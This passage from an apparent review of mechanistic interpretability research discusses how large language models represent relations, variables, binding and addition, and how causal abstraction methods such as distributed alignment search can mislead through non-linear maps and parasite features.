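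One of two explanations offered by Opiełka and colleagues is that concept-vector heads may detect the relation and pass it on to function-vector heads, which turn it into an answer in the required format. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku has some features that are active when a text mentions capital cities and others that are active just before the model names one. The 2025 study also found that concept vectors often represented the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong, as we would expect if concept-vector heads detect the relation and other heads produce the answer.

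Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may belong to a parallel backup circuit that normally contributes little. Other researchers have found that networks can compensate for a switched-off component. This explanation fits the findings that concept-vector and function-vector heads occur at similar depths and that activation patching showed no clear effect of the concept-vector heads. Researchers could test it by switching off the function-vector heads and seeing whether the concept-vector heads become more important, but Opiełka and colleagues did not study how the two interact.

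Their findings are compatible with those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the antonym features were both shared across languages and important for the answer. The Haiku experiment changed only the language, and function vectors also carry over better to a new language than to a new layout. In the 2025 study, function vectors for opposites in English and French lists were similar, and only those for multiple choice formed a separate group. The evidence that models use general concepts is therefore considerably stronger across languages than across question formats.

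### No shared "next"

The 2025 study also looked for the concepts "previous" and "next", which apply to almost any ordered material. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had to continue familiar sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday or "a" to "b". They also had to find the nearest letter or word before or after an asterisk in a row of symbols. No attention head had an RSA score above 0.16 for these relations, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for opposites, categories and translation. The representations grouped by type of task rather than by relation. Yet the 70B model was 98 per cent accurate on the familiar sequences and 62 per cent accurate on the asterisk tasks, so it must have solved them in other ways.

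Opiełka and colleagues link the missing concept to failures on letter puzzles. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". The 70B model solved 35 per cent of such puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent when the prompt gave an alphabet with two letters out of order, and none with ten or more out of order. These results are consistent with the model having memorised the alphabet without forming a general concept of "next". The link is only suggestive, because the researchers used 20 puzzles per alphabet and didn't test whether adding such a concept would help.

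The tasks may also have less in common than the word "next" suggests. Tuesday follows Monday in a fixed cycle, while a word follows an asterisk only because of its place in the prompt. RSA based on cosine similarity can also miss concepts that don't correspond to a fixed direction. For example, Llama 3 8B represents the weekdays in a circle, so the step to the next day has a different direction for each day.

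## Tracing variables, binding and addition in large models

Comparing activations across languages and formats can show that a model represents a relation, but not how it gets from a prompt to an answer. To find that out, researchers trace the computation by changing one component at a time and checking the effect on the output. They have done this most thoroughly for addition and for tasks that an ordinary program would solve with variables, such as continuing an abstract pattern or keeping track of who lives where.

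### Copying a rule from one prompt to another

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used with small networks. Each prompt has two complete examples, made of random tokens, and an incomplete third. The model completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly. These two prompts use the same tokens:

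| Rule | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |

Activation patching uses such a pair to find out what a component contributes. The researchers run the model on the ABB prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the ABA prompt, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, with its saved value. The later layers run as usual.

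This pair is informative because "ks" is the right answer to both prompts. If the head carries only the upcoming token, the copy changes nothing. If it carries the rule, the model should now continue "ks, ixe" as an ABB pattern and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both of the original prompts. Yang and colleagues measure the effect by the scores that the model gives the two tokens before softmax:

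s = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") after the copy − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") before it

Suppose "ks" starts with a score of 12 and "ixe" with 8, so the score for "ixe" minus the score for "ks" is −4. If the scores are 10 and 11 after the copy, the difference rises to 1, and the effect s is 5. To find components that carry tokens instead of rules, the researchers used pairs of prompts that follow the same rule but end in "ks, ixe" and "ixe, ks".

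A large effect shows that changing this component is sufficient to change the answer, provided the rest of the network works normally. It doesn't show that the model needs the component, because another head might carry the same rule and take over if the first one failed. To test whether a component is needed, researchers switch it off and check whether the model still gets the right answer, a method called ablation. But ablating a component can ruin the answer even if the component doesn't contain the ABA rule. Switching off the entire first layer, for example, would ruin the answer to almost any prompt. Good evidence that certain heads carry out a task therefore includes both kinds of experiment, plus a comparison with switching off other heads.

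### From tokens to variables and back

Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 70B completes these patterns in three stages. With the ABA prompt above, they work like this:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third token of each example. At the second "iac", they look back for a matching token and find it at the start of the example. They bring back the place of the match and not the token itself, which marks the second "iac" as an A.
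2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete example, where the model has recorded an A both times, and predict that the next token will also be an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look for the token that has the role of A in the incomplete example. They find "ks" and copy it to the output.

The middle stage produces what programmers call a pointer, a value that gives the location of another value. This is why the procedure can work for tokens the model has never seen together.

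The patching effects appear in this order. Copying the rule had an effect at the third token of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Copying the token had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. All three kinds of head also attend to the expected positions.

The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to check whether the heads' outputs stand for roles or for tokens, with prompts in which the same token has different roles:

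| Heads | Correlation with same role | Correlation with same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Retrieval heads show the reverse of the pattern for the other two kinds, as they should if they turn roles back into tokens.

Finally, Yang and colleagues switched off heads one by one, starting with those with the largest patching effects. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to do the same damage. The heads are therefore both sufficient and necessary for this task. But the researchers measured the damage only on this task, so the heads may well do many other things too.

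Twelve other models gave similar results, except for the four versions of GPT-2, which did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared when Llama 3.1 70B solved letter puzzles and verbal analogies. In the letter puzzles, feed-forward layers had their main effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first fetches a letter and then moves it one step along the alphabet. These puzzles used the normal alphabet, so they don't show that the procedure would work on the reordered alphabets that the same model failed on in a 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues.

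In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the outputs of the first two kinds of head were somewhat more alike when the tokens were the same, so the representation of A keeps some of the token's identity. In the first version of their paper, they say the model probably only approximates the three stages, and they suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some contents than others. In the revised version, they add a test in which a linear decoder trained to tell the two rules apart on one set of tokens was 98 per cent accurate on completely different tokens. Part of each output therefore does represent the role regardless of the token.

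The model may also represent A only as a position. In both patterns, A is always the first token of an example and B the second, so the task doesn't distinguish a symbol for A from a pointer to the first position. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with longer patterns such as AABA and ABCB. In these, the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated more strongly with a token's position in the example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the variable before it (0.33 and 0.29). A pointer to a position is still general, since any token can fill that position, but it will fail if the model confuses one position with another.

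### Abstract variables or vectors tied to a format?

The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. Yang and colleagues first reported a correlation of 0.82 between heads' scores for the two roles, and their revised paper gives 0.86. They see abstract variables in these heads, which seems to conflict with later work by Opiełka and colleagues, who consider the heads tied to format. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation are nearly perpendicular between lists and multiple-choice questions. They also write that their own concept vectors meet Yang and colleagues' two requirements for symbols, invariance to content and the use of pointers, while function vectors store content directly.

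Yang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the layout, with three tokens to a line and the same separator between them, whereas Opiełka and colleagues changed both the language and the layout. A vector that represented "A, in a list of this kind" would pass Yang's test but fail Opiełka's.

The correlation also concerns which heads matter, not what they write to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues found three heads that were among the ten most influential in all three formats they tested. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation. But for any one relation, their outputs in multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular to those in lists. So the same head can contribute to a task in several formats and still represent the task differently in each.

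The tasks differ as well. To continue an ABA pattern, a model only has to copy a token from the prompt, while the opposite of "salty" has to come from its weights. In Yang and colleagues' verbal analogies, different heads mattered most for synonyms and antonyms, and the symbolic induction heads' scores for the two relations were negatively correlated (−0.63). They measured the close match with function-vector heads on ABA and ABB patterns, so it may not hold for the relations that Opiełka and colleagues studied.

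Function vectors also don't seem to contain the answer itself, as their weak effect in late layers suggests. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* supports this reading for abstract rules. Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent and largely replaced the induction stage. It worked only if the retrieval stage was intact, so the vector behaves like a pointer that later heads have to follow.

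A direct test would present the ABA and ABB rules in several layouts, such as one token per line or sentences like "first cup, then fox, then cup", and keep the answer a single token in each. Researchers could average the outputs of the symbolic induction heads for each rule in one layout, then add the difference between the averages to the model's activations on prompts in another layout. If the model then switched rules, these heads would encode the rule independently of layout. If the switch worked only within a layout, the heads would generalize across tokens but not across layouts. Repeating the test with opposites and synonyms would show whether the result is the same for relations that depend on word meaning.

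### Who lives where

Retrieval heads can find "ks" only if the model has already linked "ks" to the role of A. Linking a value to a variable, or an attribute to an entity, is called binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with short texts about two people. In one of them, Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, but the text names only the countries. If asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". It can recall the capital of Thailand from its weights, but it has to represent the link between Bob and Thailand in its activations.

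Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, a binding ID, by adding a vector to their activations:

Alice: f(Alice) + b(1)  France: g(France) + c(1)

Bob: f(Bob) + b(2)  Thailand: g(Thailand) + c(2)

Here f and g represent the person and the country, and b and c are the labels for people and countries. The model identifies where Bob lives by looking for the country whose label matches Bob's.

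If this is right, exchanging the labels should exchange the homes. Feng and Steinhardt estimated c(2) − c(1) by subtracting the average activation of countries in first place from that of countries in second place, which averaged out the differences between individual countries. They then added the result to "France" and subtracted it from "Thailand" in LLaMA 30B. Measured against the original text, accuracy fell from 99 to 0 per cent for the first person and from 100 to 3 per cent for the second, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the people's labels had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both sets of labels, the labels matched again and accuracy returned to 97 and 99 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same length made no difference.

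The labels also work in other tasks. With three people in the text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from a different task. Accuracy was 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruit and 71 per cent with labels from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent for labels from the task itself and 33 per cent for guessing. Labels from short biographies did less well, at 47 per cent. These results are good evidence that the models reuse labels across tasks. The interventions were more effective in larger models. One question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, so binding IDs are not the only way these models bind. In Li and Webb's small networks, labels that the researchers computed from half of the names also worked on the other half.

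In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt changed the signals that mark each token's position until Alice and Bob had exchanged positions. The answers hardly changed. Later researchers, whose work *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews, concluded that the labels record order, with one for the first pair, another for the second and so on. The two findings are compatible if the model computes the order early and stores it in the activations, where it stays even if the position signal changes.

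### One entry in a long list

Labels for "first" and "second" are enough for two people, but the number of places a model can keep apart may be limited. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists. A short version of their experiment uses two prompts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

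The researchers copy the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first, just before the model fetches its answer. What the model says next reveals what the activation contained:

| Content of the copied activation | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "Second entry in the list" (positional) | jam |
| "The entry with Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
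| Nothing relevant | tea |

In lists of 20 entries, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last entries. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the other answers were entries near the correct one. The model compensated with the other two mechanisms, which pick out one entry precisely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

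The model needs a reflexive pointer because attention only reaches backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't include anything about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name labelled "tea". It has to get a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. The model did not say "cod" when they copied the activation into the first prompt, but it did when they copied from one layer later, after the model had fetched the word.

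They then wrote the mixture as a formula. The score of entry i is

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve around p, whose width σ depends on the place in the list, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the probabilities from this formula and those from Gemma 2 2B was about 0.95. A version that used only the exact position reached 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every entry the same probability.

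The mechanisms are general, because they work for any names and drinks, but they are less exact than variables in a program, which can retrieve the eleventh of 20 stored pairs as reliably as the first. When the researchers put filler text between the entries, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even less precise, which may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. The balance between the mechanisms can also differ between model designs. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how it depends on the way a model encodes position, using the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones combined.

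The model also doesn't seem to keep a bound value in a lasting slot. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two objects each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the token for one object, a probe could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that models read the value again from its source when they need it. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models represent traits of the current entity and the previous one along largely perpendicular directions, but can use the information about the previous entity for fewer purposes. Models below the frontier struggled with a task that probably requires several bindings on one token. Newer frontier models could do it, so they may have better mechanisms than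 the open models in most of these studies.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the result. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

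The feature for 6 plus 9 also helps the model predict times in an astronomical table and years in a bibliography. It is general in that it serves 81 different sums of two-digit numbers, from 16 + 19 to 96 + 99, in many kinds of text. But it is only one entry in a table. The sum of 4 and 9 needs a different entry, and neither entry represents what addition is. The table needs 100 entries to cover the last digits of all sums, while a list of all sums of two-digit numbers would need 8,100. So a part can pass the tests of use, extension and reuse even though the whole computation combines a table with an estimate and follows no textbook algorithm.

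Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, finding that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of all answers that fit. For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost results from 90 to 99, another odd results, and a third results that end in 5. All three boost 95, though no neuron computes the sum. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

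Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more order in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They fitted the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in three models, including GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, with a helix, a curve that goes round in circles as it moves forward:

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C places the curve in the activation space. The first coordinate grows with the number and gives its size. The circle for T = 10 gives the last digit, and the circle for T = 2 shows whether the number is even. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the models build the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and interventions confirmed that the helix matters for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models combine the circles with the Clock method, which small networks use for modular addition.

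These accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A neuron for results ending in 5 could form the circle for T = 10 together with neurons for the other nine digits, though on its own it looks like an isolated trick. The helix also contains both the approximate size and the exact last digit, which Claude 3.5 Haiku processes on separate paths. According to *Close enough?*, Zhou and colleagues found a comparable division in 2024, in which feed-forward layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and attention layers use faster waves for remainders.

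The two accounts lead to different expectations about mistakes. If a model had only a loose collection of heuristics, it should fail on problems that few of them cover. If it computes with a helix, its mistakes should come from noise and follow the structure of the numbers. *Close enough?* cites two findings that favour the helix. The closer an answer's representation is to regular waves, the more accurate the model tends to be. And in additions of up to ten digits, models tend to be off by one because noise pushes a signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits. Individual neurons may still implement heuristics, but these findings suggest that the neurons are better organised than the word "bag" implies.

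How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects what it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models of many kinds represent numbers with waves. But when the researchers trained models on addition from scratch, circles formed reliably only if the numbers took up several tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, which circles are useful for computing. If the whole answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the training method affects which one the model learns. Models can also split a calculation into parts smaller than a token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that they calculate digit by digit, and *Close enough?* describes separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that store a three-digit number as one token.

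Models also use some of these mechanisms for tasks that don't look like arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months and days of the week, using base-10 addition rather than, as one might expect, addition on a circle with 12 or 7 places. It can evidently be easier for a model to reuse a general procedure for numbers than to develop a special one for each cycle.

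### What this means for symbols

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence against Marcus's view that a network needs built-in operations over variables, since Llama learned its own in training. They also see some support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model seems to have mastered abstract patterns by developing a form of symbol processing. But their claim that networks can acquire such abilities only in this way is too strong, because some of Li and Webb's small networks solved new prompts before any symbolic mechanism was detectable.

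Much of the evidence that human thought is symbolic comes from what people can do, such as combining ideas, producing new ones and learning quickly. In *Whither Symbols in the Era of Advanced Neural Networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that these abilities no longer show that the mind works with symbols, because neural networks now have them too. They still think symbolic systems are useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve, partly because networks learn these abilities from data that symbolic systems generated.

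The two arguments are in tension, although Taylor Webb is an author of both papers. If language models have these abilities because they developed symbols internally, they are not counterexamples to the claim that the abilities require symbols. Griffiths and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest if the models' internal processes are not symbolic.

Which description fits better depends on how exact a symbol has to be. The symbolic induction heads handle arbitrary tokens and point to values stored elsewhere, which is enough for a loose definition. Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a stricter one. They wanted to guarantee that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and only rules that ignore which name fills which place can guarantee this. In the models, the variables keep some of the token's identity, and neighbouring places in a list become hard to tell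 apart. A model that can handle one arrangement is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to handle the other, and this becomes less likely as the list gets longer.

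## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Patching experiments can suggest that a model follows an algorithm, such as the three stages that seem to complete ABA patterns. Causal abstraction tests the whole algorithm at once. Researchers write the algorithm down with named variables and propose where the network holds each one. They check whether changing the network in those places has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. If it does, the algorithm is an accurate, simplified description of what causes what inside the network.

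### A relation between relations

A standard example is a task from psychology in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, "same" or "different". The answer is yes for "circle, circle, star, star" and for "circle, square, star, moon", but no for "circle, circle, star, moon". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that psychologists use this task to test abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not.

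If the objects are a, b, c and d, an obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. P is true if a = b, and Q is true if c = d. The answer is yes if P and Q have the same value. A network with perfect accuracy might use this algorithm, or it might work out the answer from all four objects without representing P.

To find out, researchers use an interchange intervention. They take the value that a variable has for one input, the source, and put it into a run on another input, the base:

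| Run | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle, star, moon | true | false | no |
| Source: square, triangle, heart, heart | false | true | no |
| Base, with P from the source | false | false | yes |

The algorithm predicts yes after the swap, although the right answer for both inputs is no. In the network, researchers make the same swap by patching the activations they think hold P. A single yes could be luck, so they repeat the test with many pairs of inputs.

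The formal definition needs a map τ that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Suppose numbers stand for the objects, and two neurons compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both neurons are at zero if a = b, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so τ can set P to true whenever the two are equal. Each intervention i on the network also needs a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

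τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i in an agreed set. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In the basic version, each variable must also have neurons of its own. Researchers usually test only interchange interventions, because these insert values that real inputs produce.

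### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely have particular neurons dedicated to a variable. According to Geiger and colleagues, an earlier search of a network trained on the task with two pairs found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. The researchers found a match only after rotating the activation space so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training:

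1. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many coordinates the variable may take up.
2. They rotate the activations of a base and a source, replace those coordinates of the base with the source's, rotate back and let the network finish its run.
3. They compare the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
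4. They repeat the swaps on pairs that they did not use for training. The share of answers that match the algorithm's predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the variable takes up one coordinate, the rotation amounts to a direction v of length 1, and the swap changes the base activation h_b to

h_b + (v · (h_s − h_b)) v

where h_s is the source activation. The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along v, and the swap moves the base by that amount.

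A simple algorithm for subject-verb agreement has one variable, which records whether the subject is singular or plural and determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model Pythia 1B implements this algorithm, using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. In the best layer, swapping the variable's value multiplied the odds of the verb form the algorithm predicts, relative to the original form, by about 70.

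### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say that the map has to be a rotation, and some variables may need a more complicated one. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as is true of all finite texts.
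- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give every variable a place in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions. The second, for example, is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first rewrites the activations that real inputs produce, using new coordinates chosen so that no two activations share a value on any coordinate. A single coordinate is then enough to identify the input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm.

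An interchange intervention mixes the coordinates of two inputs. In the example above, P's coordinate comes from "square, triangle, heart, heart" and the others from "circle, circle, star, moon". If no real input has this combination, the map can assign it to any unused activation. The algorithm outputs yes for this combination, so the proof picks an activation from which the network also outputs yes. An unused one is always available because the possible combinations can be put in a list, while the activations that lead to a given answer form a continuum, which has too many points to list.

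The network therefore only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. Everything else, including the algorithm's predictions, is built into the map.

This creates what Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they learn nothing about the network from a match. Researchers who use probes face a similar choice, since a flexible probe can learn a task by itself.

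### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new inputs. To test this in practice, Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They began with small three-layer networks trained on the task with two pairs. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are harder to find there. The drop disappeared with the more flexible maps, which also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

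In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm the network had learned, because they had trained it to hold that algorithm's variables in its second layer. The task was to say yes if a = b and c = d, or if c = d and e = f. One algorithm evaluates the two "and" conditions separately. Another checks whether c = d, and whether at least one of a = b and e = f is true. Both always give the same answer. With rotations, the learned algorithm scored close to 100 per cent in that layer. The other algorithm scored about 75 per cent in one version and 65 per cent in the version with the roles reversed. With flexible maps, this difference almost vanished, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm the network had learned.

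The researchers then studied Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, the first sentence tells of two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and the second breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABBA, as in this example, the answer is the first name. Otherwise it is the second.

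With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, whatever their size. These models can't do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve it.

The maps needed for a good match became simpler as training went on. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later. Rotations followed the model's accuracy more closely, and came close to a perfect match only at the end. The eight-layer map's score is therefore uninformative, but the drop in the complexity needed is some evidence that training gave the variable a simple, roughly linear form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion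 formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. The most useful result comes from an appendix, where the researchers tested with entirely different names. The flexible map no longer worked on the random network, but on the trained network it still scored 100 per cent, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random network had probably learned something about particular names, while the map for the trained network used a distinction that also applied to new ones.

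### A subspace that works through a dormant pathway

Even a map with one direction can mislead, because patching that direction can change the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) called this an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for the base and 1 for the source, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both, but the network's answer would change if it rose above 0.5. Neither number carries the variable, because the first has no effect and the second never varies. But if researchers patch along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), the base changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now above 0.5, so the answer changes and v appears to carry the variable. Copying the whole activation from the source would have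 changed the base to (1, 0) and left the answer the same.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. For example, a real variable may lie along a direction with a component that later layers ignore, and patching it would then wrongly look suspicious. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply is a good reason not to reject every direction with an ignored component, but a successful patch may still join two things the network keeps separate.

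### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* makes a broader version of the argument that doesn't depend on a dormant pathway. Suppose we add a neuron to a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but has no connections to later layers, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. Even so, a map can link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so that replacing "man" with "woman" in an intervention turns "is" into "are". The model then appears to implement a rule by which women take plural verbs.

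Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a link a parasite feature, and they treat the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case of it. A parasite feature needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. The model can use both directions, as long as it doesn't use the first to control the second.

Linear maps are especially prone to this problem if they can stretch the space as well as rotate it. A swap then takes the form

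h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

where r is the direction in which the map reads the difference and w the direction in which it writes the change. The only requirement is that r · w = 1. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for men and 1 for women, and the second is negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. "The man" is at (−1, −2) and "the woman" at (1, −2), since both are singular. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), a swap from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 4), which is plural. A swap between two men changes nothing.

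A rotation has to read and write in the same direction, so any rotation can shift the second coordinate in this example by at most 1, and the result stays singular. A rotation could work if the gap between "man" and "woman" were more than twice as wide. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasites can exist for both kinds of map, though under stricter conditions for rotations.

They also found parasites in real models, using maps that rotate the whole space and then stretch only two of its dimensions. They tested the rule about women and plural verbs on Qwen2 1.5B as well as Pythia 1B. In the best layers, these maps multiplied the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts by about 17, compared with 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. Rotations may therefore also find parasites, although the researchers leave this open.

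The rule about verbs is easy to reject because the models don't follow it without an intervention. A case from arithmetic is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B answers 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions correctly, and in the proposed algorithm it carries a 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. If the model works this way, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but with the slightly more flexible map they found one that passed the test.

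Two checks suggest that it was a parasite. First, the researchers trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent every time, even though no sensible method of addition adds 7 when it carries. Second, they removed the two dimensions that the map had found, and the model still got 98.8 per cent of additions right, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. The dimensions therefore hardly matter for addition, although other components might have compensated for the loss. Llama could still represent the carry in a non-linear way.

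The geometry of the carry also differed from that of a genuine variable. In a plot of its two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that steered the output. For ordinary number agreement, the two directions could be aligned, and the prompts already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues draw a different lesson from the theorem about unrestricted maps. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if any map makes the interventions match. Such a map lets researchers control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables and predict what would happen under every intervention the algorithm describes. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much.

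The difference becomes clear when we predict behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a child can solve the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child has a general way of comparing objects, we should expect it to work with arrows too. For a network to generalize in this way, its own processing has to give P the right value for inputs that weren't used to fit the map. If the map is contrived, we have no reason to expect this.

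They apply similar reasoning to representation. For part of a network to represent that a = b, it should carry information about whether a = b, the network should use that information, and the part should be capable of being wrong. If a network treats a circle and an oval as the same and therefore gives the wrong answer, we would naturally say that it misrepresented them. But this makes sense only if the general algorithm is a better explanation than one with a special exception for ovals. So a claim about representation depends on more than whether an algorithm matches the network perfectly.

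On this view, linear maps are a reasonable starting point because later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would cope with altered versions of its task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price was between two numbers, and an altered version gave the price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues also report that no one had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map.

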